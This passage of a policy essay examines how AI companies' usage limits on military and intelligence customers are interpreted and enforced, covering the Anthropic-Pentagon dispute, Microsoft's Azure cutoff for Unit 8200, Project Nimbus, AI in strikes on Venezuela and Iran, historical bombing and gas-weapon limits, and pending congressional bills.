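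Other judges had upheld the programme, and the legal disagreement over "relevant" was real. Defenders of the "any lawful use" clause could fairly point out that the courts and Congress eventually corrected the government's reading. But the correction took nine years and depended on a leak that the government prosecuted.

### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but nobody elected Amodei. If a handful of companies make the best models and each forbids what its executives dislike, private firms will decide how the country may defend itself. A company that now blocks autonomous weapons might later block any support for a war it opposes.

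The argument about dependence is also strong. Thayer (2026), writing for a policy institute sympathetic to the administration, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Armed forces have to train with their tools and plan around them. If ten suppliers impose ten different policies, officers must know which model powers each program and what each policy means. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a version of this argument when it held that the secretary could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use by every contractor.

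Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible in surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) made a similar case to the D.C. Circuit in a brief on the department's large collections of personal data. Much of Americans' privacy used to depend on the cost of paying people to read the files. Once a model can read all of them, rules that were adequate for human analysts may permit far more than their drafters expected.

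Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei presented both limits as conclusions from testing and from knowledge of how the models fail, and said he did not want to second-guess military operations. On this view, the restriction is like a manufacturer's refusal to certify a tyre for racing.

At the appeal hearing, the judges treated the unreliability of Anthropic's model as a point against the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Those are fair reasons to be careful with Claude, but they are equally good reasons to keep any company's model from choosing targets on its own. The department's demand for unrestricted use is hard to reconcile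 with them.

The reliability argument has an obvious weakness: it no longer holds once a later model passes the right tests. Anthropic would then have to lift the limit or admit that its objection was partly moral. Amodei's side had already acknowledged the moral objection, telling the court that dropping the restrictions would contradict the company's "deeply held values". The surveillance argument does not expire in the same way, but it is an argument for new legislation, with the contract as a stopgap until Congress acts.

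The government is right that elected institutions have a better claim than a company to make the final rules. But that is a much clearer reason to buy from another supplier or pass a law than to label a domestic supplier a security risk. The argument also assumes that "lawful" reflects what elected institutions decided. In the case of section 215, lawyers chose the meaning of a word in the statute, a secret court approved it, and most of the legislators who had voted for that word did not know what it had come to permit.

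## What is known of how states use the models, and who can check

Anthropic restricted how the Defense Department could use Claude but could not see whether the department complied. The restrictions were purely contractual, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, directly observe how the department used the model, or access the prompts that officers typed.

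Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score and records it. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block a request or change an answer. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to target American naval forces with Claude, presumably through an ordinary account. Anthropic would not have seen a similar attempt by an American officer to target Iranian ships with Claude Gov.

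Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could see, because the government was accusing it of wanting control over operations. The government had strong reason to dispute that claim, but it offered no evidence against it in the California case.

Anthropic's restrictions differed from an "any lawful use" clause because the company set the limit, but under both the department judged its own compliance. Suppose officers spend twenty minutes checking each target that Claude proposes, and a year later they spend forty seconds. The wording of a rule that a human must make the final decision has not changed, but in practice the rule now requires much less. Anthropic could not detect this. Someone inside the department could compare the times or look for a rise in the monthly risk scores. The scores alone could mislead, since a request to rank targets might score the same however carefully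 an officer checked the answer. An investigator would also need the department's guidance to its officers, the modern equivalent of the Air Ministry's directives and letters.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more power over its customer, but it still learned of the problem from reporters. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services, according to *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2025). The company said it was enforcing its terms of service to stop customers using its products for mass surveillance of civilians.

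Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company can see both kinds of use in its own usage records without opening a customer's files. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The New Arab, went further than Smith, reporting that Microsoft's review had "determined" that the company's products were helping mass surveillance.

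The Associated Press had published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products that February, and Microsoft employees had protested. The company withdrew the services only after the August report, which gave details of a particular unit and store of data.

The withdrawal may have done little to help the people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded. The Guardian reported, in an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Unnamed intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes.

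Microsoft treated the case as a breach of its terms. Nobody has published what Unit 8200 thought those terms allowed, or whether anyone there had read them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unit gradually expanded a permitted use or ignored the limit from the start.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may have agreed in advance not to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply Israel with cloud and machine-learning services. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, the Israeli finance ministry announced at the time that the services were for "the government, the defense establishment and others".

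The reported terms come from leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and from people familiar with the negotiations. According to the investigation republished by The Wire, the contract prohibits the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaches their terms of service. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting The Guardian's version, adds that they cannot suspend or withdraw access over such a breach. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations, but their denial mainly concerns a separate allegation about a secret "winking mechanism" for sidestepping legal orders. It does not settle whether they gave up the power to suspend service.

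Google had described the arrangement differently, telling The Intercept (2024) that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". In another statement, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said the work was "not directed at" sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

Google's account and the leaked terms can both be true, because a ministry can promise to obey the terms of service while Google promises not to cut it off for breaking them. Google's statement that the contract is not directed at intelligence work describes the contract's purpose but doesn't bar an intelligence agency from using it. If the leak is accurate, the lack of any known suspension by either company is not evidence of whether Nimbus customers complied. Nobody has confirmed that Unit 8200 moved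 its recordings to Amazon under this contract, but if it did, the leaked terms gave Amazon no right to respond as Microsoft did.

### The raid in Venezuela

On 13 February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Palantir, whose software the military uses widely, had supplied Claude. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation, and the department declined to comment, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026).

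The court record later came close to confirming the story, because it includes the department's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. But the judgment does not name the operation or describe what Claude did, which could have been summarising intercepted messages or helping to plan the assault.

Reporters also had trouble establishing which limit applied. Fortune reported in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) that Anthropic barred "lethal" and "kinetic" uses, so any direct part in the gunfire would probably have broken its terms. The court described a narrower restriction, on lethal *autonomous* warfare. That wording would have allowed Claude to help soldiers plan a raid in which they killed people. Anyone who judged the raid by Anthropic's public policy might therefore have found a breach where the department's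 own terms allowed the use.

The department counted the executive's question among its reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask someone to find out, and the department's response gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

An anonymous source told Fox News that Anthropic had visibility into classified use and was confident that all of it complied. This conflicts with the company's sworn evidence, which deserves more weight because the government did not rebut it. The two accounts are compatible only if Anthropic was relying on what partners told it, since the court's finding concerns only *direct* visibility. In that case its confidence depended on their assurances being accurate. In February Anthropic also had an interest in reassuring the public that nobody had misused Claude, while in court it benefited from showing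 that it had no control.

### AI and the war with Iran

There is official evidence that the American military used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". Maven is a Palantir platform for intelligence and targeting. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) does not name any commercial model.

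He named one the next month, in a lawsuit over gas turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing xAI for allegedly running turbines at a data centre without permits. The Justice Department argued that cutting the power would harm military operations, and submitted a sworn statement in which Stanley said that Maven used a version of xAI's Grok. According to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, Stanley credited Maven with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

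Common Dreams attributes those strikes to Grok itself. But Maven first ran on Claude, and according to AFP, the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. The statement therefore confirms that Grok was in the system but does not show what it contributed to any strike. The government also had an interest in making Grok sound indispensable. Despite its headline, eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

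Which model was used matters because the suppliers had set different limits. Anthropic barred lethal autonomous warfare, while xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses. An officer working through a single list of targets in Maven could have been subject to different companies' terms from one task to the next.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. In June the department was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026).

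That month Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He still thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web points out that he could hardly know this without knowing how the military had used the models. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the military also said humans made the final calls, so he may have been relying on its general account of its procedures.

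Even proof that Claude had suggested the school as a target would not show that the military had broken Anthropic's limit. The limit covers only who makes the decision, and an officer who approves the wrong target has still made it.

Critics argue that the pace of the strikes made human review a formality. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked whether they were "the right targets". In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said commanders were using AI systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

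The pace is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not prove the charge. One officer reviewing every target alone would have had less than a minute and a half for each. A hundred teams sharing the work would have had nearly two and a half hours for each, and staff could have checked some targets before the war began. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spent on each proposal and how often they rejected one. The department may have this information, but Stanley's testimony included only the number of targets, the number of users and the time saved.

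### Why few known violations prove little

Information about these cases came from leaks, anonymous officials and lawsuits, including one about air pollution. None of it came from routine compliance checks. Such sources reveal only a small and unrepresentative share of what happens on classified networks.

Suppose an agency breaks a limit 50 times a year, and outsiders have a one per cent chance of discovering each breach. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that they discover none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. An agency that never breaks the limit will also have no discovered breaches. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely at the start of the year should still see about a 38 per cent chance that the agency is breaking the limit if no breach has been discovered by the end.

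Secrecy hides compliance as well. An officer may have dropped a plan because Anthropic's terms ruled it out, or a military lawyer may have told analysts not to run a search. Records of such decisions would be the best evidence that a usage policy restrains a state, but the department has no obvious reason to publish them. Amodei told the department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation. Officers may never have wanted to do what the terms prohibited, or they may have read the terms loosely enough to avoid any conflict, or ignored them without telling him.

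Staff are probably less likely to leak gradual drift than a flagrant breach. An analyst who sees colleagues recording a whole population's phone calls may go to a newspaper, but has no single event to report if the unit has shortened its target reviews a little each month, with a lawyer approving each change.

OpenAI's plan to involve employees with security clearances might let it see more than Anthropic could, but it is unclear how much those employees will see, and they could not freely tell the public what they learned. Inspectors general and congressional committees are better placed to demand the records. To detect drift, they would need several years of risk scores, review times and rejection rates, and the instructions officers were following at the time.

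## Where the bombing history fits AI usage policies and where it does not

Limits on bombing and limits on AI use both depend on open-ended terms that somebody has to interpret, often in secret. They differ more in who can refuse, who competes with whom, and what happens to those who refuse.

| Feature | Limits on bombing | Limits on state use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open wording | "Military objective", which had no binding definition in 1939 | "Appropriate human judgment", "mass surveillance" |
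| Who interprets | The air force and its ministry | The company under a usage policy, the customer's lawyers under an "any lawful use" clause |
| Outside review | Almost none during the war | Courts for contracts and some surveillance, very little for targeting abroad |
| Secrecy | Secret orders, visible results | Often secret orders and hidden results |
| Competitive pressure | An enemy that might gain from restraint | Rival states and rival suppliers |
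| Precedent | Earlier raids and earlier readings | Earlier approvals, and terms other suppliers accepted |
| Cost of refusing | A weaker war effort, as officials saw it | Lost contracts and possible exclusion from government work |

AI usage policies most resemble the bombing rules in their wording. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from the Pentagon's directive 3000.09, has lacked a clear definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that under this phrase a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own without a person approving each target. Most people who hear "human judgment" probably picture something stricter, just as Chamberlain's listeners in 1938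 probably pictured crews who could see the factory they were bombing.

Secrecy is a worse problem for AI than it was for bombing. Stokes and Bell could criticise the bombing of Berlin and Hamburg because everyone knew the cities had burned. But the damage from a strike doesn't show whether a model proposed the target or how long an officer spent checking it.

Competition among suppliers has no real counterpart in the bombing history, since the Air Ministry could not choose a looser Hague convention. When Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, he was treating their contracts as a precedent. This kind of precedent works faster than the ratchet argument suggests, because a state can cite it without waiting for another war.

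Refusing has also become riskier. In 1944 General Spaatz resisted the British plan to attack German morale and kept his command. In June 2026, by contrast, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Anthropic's Washington case, trade groups warned that technology firms would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. The groups were arguing for their members' interests, and a firm can also reduce that risk by dropping its limits.

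The British files suggest that a wide reading mostly serves to justify a change that officials want for other reasons. If that holds for AI, predicting whether a limit will last should start with how badly the customer wants the forbidden use and whether another supplier will provide it.

### Objections to the comparison

The Air Ministry wanted to carry out the bombing that its own limits restrained. An AI company is not a belligerent, so it gains no military advantage from reading its usage policy widely. It can refuse a sale or withdraw later, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, whereas nobody who supplied the RAF could veto a raid on Essen. But a company can withdraw only if it learns of the misuse and has kept the power to act. Microsoft learned from reporters, Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered, and Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to suspend Israel's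 access.

A usage policy is also a contract rather than a law. This makes it stronger in one way, because either party can go to court, whereas a German civilian in 1943 had no court that would hear a complaint about British bombing. It is weaker in other ways, because the people an agency tracks or bombs are not parties to the contract, and the two sides can change any term by agreement. They therefore have less need to read the terms widely. The comparison fits better when a contract allows "any lawful use", because the law then sets the limits.

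Another objection to the comparison is that states also face domestic courts. This is largely right for surveillance at home, although an appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant" only after nine years and a leak. The objection is weak for targeting abroad, where American judges have been reluctant to intervene and the people being bombed can rarely sue. The bombing history is therefore a better guide to AI in targeting than to AI in domestic surveillance.

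Rival suppliers may matter more than reinterpretation, because a state that dislikes one company's limit can buy from another company instead of reinterpreting the limit. The Pentagon's actions in 2026 support this objection. By September, it had nearly finished moving its classified work from Claude to suppliers with looser terms.

This objection has only a partial answer. Few companies make the best models, so a state has few to choose from, and a replacement supplier may also set limits that the state can read widely. OpenAI even tightened its surveillance clause after signing. But better drafting by one company does little to stop a state from moving to the supplier with the fewest limits. Only a rule that binds the state itself, or every supplier, would do that.

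Most government use of AI is probably harmless office work, and a policy that treated every request to shorten a memo as suspect would be a nuisance. But harmless work can lead to other uses. The British leaflet flights of 1939 helped persuade the air force to train for night bombing. Similarly, once a model has been cleared for secret work and connected to a department's data, moving from summarising reports to ranking targets takes little extra effort. This is a reason for policies to allow routine office work and strictly limit the few uses that could kill or track people.

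### A limit that held: poison gas

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany burned each other's cities but did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield or from the air, although many people had expected it. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* traces the ban on gas to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where delegates prohibited shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. They agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but that ban did not last, so the gas ban's early date cannot fully explain why it held.

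In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, a method not literally covered by the existing ban on gas shells. It argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. After the war, the chemical industry and the armed forces' gas departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. This alarmed people so much that it revived the campaign for a ban.

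At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning it only against cities and other large groups of civilians, "in the same manner as high explosives may be limited". The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through an absolute ban on first use. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

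Under the experts' rule, governments could have disputed whether a gas attack's target was a city or an army depot inside one, as they did with bombing. Hughes's version prohibited the first use of gas against any target, which removed that argument.

Historians usually give three reasons why the ban on gas held in the Second World War: fear of retaliation, abhorrence reinforced by law and public opinion, and armed forces that were not ready to use it.

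Fear of retaliation clearly mattered. Legro (2000) finds that it significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But Britain and Germany could retaliate with incendiary bombs as well as gas, and fear of incendiary bombs restrained Britain only until 1940. The United States also did not use gas against Japanese troops in island caves, although Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation in kind there. They may understate the threat, since Japan had used chemical weapons itself. Italy did use gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against an enemy that had none. That fits the retaliation theory, but Italy also claimed that Ethiopia was not a "civilized nation", which suggests that it thought the ban protected only some people.

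Militaries also had real doubts about gas, especially in Germany. Legro reports that many of Germany's newest agents were not in usable form when the war began and that raw materials then ran short. Some officers elsewhere were enthusiastic. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* quotes the American general Alden Waitt, who called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared partly because the ban had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

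Ordinary soldiers did not strongly abhor gas. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii and finds that up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan. Only 24 per cent would have used it first, while the other 67 per cent wanted it only in retaliation, which was close to the line Hughes had drawn.

The bright line against gas and the fear of retaliation probably worked together. Each government could tell fairly easily whether the other had used gas, and neither could pass it off as the accidental result of a lawful attack. Intent was harder to judge in bombing, because a bomb that missed a factory looked much like one aimed at the houses next to it. A raid that one side called military could therefore give the other a reason to retaliate.

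Only a few uses of AI allow a bright line. A ban on letting a model decide to launch nuclear weapons leaves little to interpret, but autonomy in other weapons is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed point at which surveillance becomes "mass". Unlike with bombing, states have little reason to fear retaliation for breaking a limit on AI use, because an enemy usually can't tell whether a model helped to choose a target. An enemy that found out would probably copy the method. In the dispute over Anthropic's terms, the government was the one threatening retaliation, so the threat worked against the limit.

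Military doubts about gas do have a counterpart in AI, because current models are unreliable. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. But armies never made gas a standard weapon, whereas the Pentagon is investing heavily in AI and the models keep improving. Doubts about reliability are therefore likely to protect a limit on AI use only for a short time.

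### Remedies that do not need a new law

Companies could replace broad terms with narrow prohibitions that name the forbidden act. The ban on gas is good evidence for this approach, although the gas cylinders of 1915 show that a prohibition can be too narrow. A ban on autonomous weapons could leave a similar gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that a weapon system now includes the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that fires. If a ban covers only the drone, the software can select targets without breaking it.

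Exceptions need the same care, since the unit that bombed the Tabqa Dam got round a clear no-strike list by declaring an emergency.

A second proposal is to publish interpretations. The British record gives this some support, since Street feared that frankness might provoke protests. But publication might not have stopped the campaign, because Churchill had already spoken openly of destroying German cities.

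A company could publish how it interprets a rule without revealing an operation. OpenAI, for instance, could say whether "appropriate human judgment" lets one officer authorise attacks on a whole class of targets for two hours. Outsiders could then see whether the interpretation changes from year to year, which they cannot do if the company keeps its precedents private.

Some people would prefer an outside adjudicator. In Kosovo, allies with a veto kept NATO aircraft away from some targets, so review before an attack can work. The Coenca firm's hearing came eleven years after the bombing, too late to affect it. The secret court that approved the bulk collection of phone records ruled in advance, but its judges heard only from the government. An adjudicator for AI would need access to classified records and somebody to argue for the stricter reading. It would also have to judge whether the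 customer's interpretation was reasonable, since an honest interpretation can still be unreasonable.

Michael complained that officers could not wait for a supplier's permission. The same objection would apply to an adjudicator who had to approve every operation. An adjudicator who instead reviewed types of use in advance, and a sample of cases afterwards, would avoid most of that delay.

Technical enforcement has no counterpart in 1942, because limits on targets could not be built into a bomb. A model can refuse a request, at least in principle. But it often can't tell whether a request is lawful, and an officer can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. A refusal in the middle of an attack could also get people killed. Built-in limits now carry a legal risk too, since the D.C. Circuit majority counted the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the case for excluding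 it.

Keeping records of AI use may be more practical than blocking requests. The nearest wartime equivalent is the photographs behind the Butt Report, which showed officials how badly bomber crews were missing their targets. Those officials still went on to aim at whole towns. Records will protect people only if someone who can stop a practice reads them and wants to stop it.

### Bills in Congress

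A law could bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought AI from. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models. On autonomous weapons, Congress had mostly asked for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) says the department must brief Congress when it changes directive 3000.09, report each year on lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress within 30 days if it waives the directive.

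After the dispute with Anthropic, several Democratic senators proposed firmer limits:

- On 17 March, Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill with three prohibitions. According to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the Pentagon could not use AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, or to fire autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation.
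- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons.
- Adam Schiff's bill would put a named commander in charge of any use of force with these weapons. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) says it would also require detailed records of how a system selected its targets and protect staff who report misuse.
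- Chris Coons and Jack Reed would require that operators be able to monitor autonomous systems and shut them down. Their bill would also tell the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026).

The Coons and Reed text advanced furthest. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of it into the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft bans using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a way for operators to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each target. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would ban using AI to monitor,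 track, profile or target people in the United States, though Liang finds its protections against surveillance less specific than those in the rival bills. The House version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive within a year.

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, reported in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the committee's draft. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put such limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

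The executive branch was moving faster. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how he would reduce them if the new version curtailed human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

The 1977 Protocol shows that a law can achieve more by describing the practice it is meant to stop, as the Protocol did with area bombing. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't describe a practice, so a law that repeated it would let the Pentagon decide much of what it means. The Senate draft's requirements for intervention and records are more useful because an inspector could check whether a system met them.

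The directive also lets the deputy secretary waive its review process for "urgent military need", which is close to the old plea of necessity. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft does not specify whether this waiver would survive. Slotkin's bill has its own exception for autonomous weapons, but Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the secretary of defense would have to grant it personally and in writing, which would at least identify who decided there was an emergency.

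Legislation can also loosen a limit. Congress itself wrote the "war-sustaining" standard into law in 2009.

### The case for leaving limits to elected governments

Some people think that only elected governments should set these limits, and that a company should either sell its model without restricting lawful uses or not sell it at all. They argue that even a military they don't trust is accountable, because officers answer to ministers or secretaries, who answer to a legislature, and commanders can be held personally responsible under the law of war. Company executives are not accountable in these ways, and Google's withdrawal of its pledges in 2025 shows how easily a company can abandon limits it set for itself.

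Companies also know less than their customers about what a limit will prevent. Michael complained in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* that Anthropic's terms ruled out "directing interceptions", among other uses. An executive who bans autonomous weapons may be thinking of drones that hunt people, but the ban could also cover a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a city, where the target is a machine and the system has only seconds to respond.

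The bombing record partly supports this view. Stimson, a member of the president's cabinet, kept Kyoto off the list of atomic targets, and governments negotiated the treaty that outlawed area bombing. Few people would want Avro, which built the Lancaster bomber, to have decided where the RAF could use it. A public rule also treats every supplier alike, so it removes the advantage a company gains by accepting looser terms than its rivals.

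A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic had feared both uses. If the spokesman is right, a company's ban on them adds little, but the department would also give up little by accepting it.

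This is a strong case for giving elected institutions the final say, but a weaker one for giving no one else a say, because in practice "the government" often means the ministry that wants to use the weapon. Parliament questioned Sinclair repeatedly about bombing and got misleading answers. Slotkin told Pentagon nominees at a hearing that they had "really no law" to guide them on AI, and blamed Congress. Until a legislature acts, removing a company's limits leaves the decision with the executive. The argument also doesn't cover sales to unelected governments, and the foreigners whom a strike may kill have no vote even when the government is elected.

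A company could answer much of the argument by agreeing that its limit will lapse once the legislature passes a specific rule on the same use. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would then give way to a statute defining when such weapons are allowed, even one looser than the company liked, but not to a memorandum from the department that wanted to use them.
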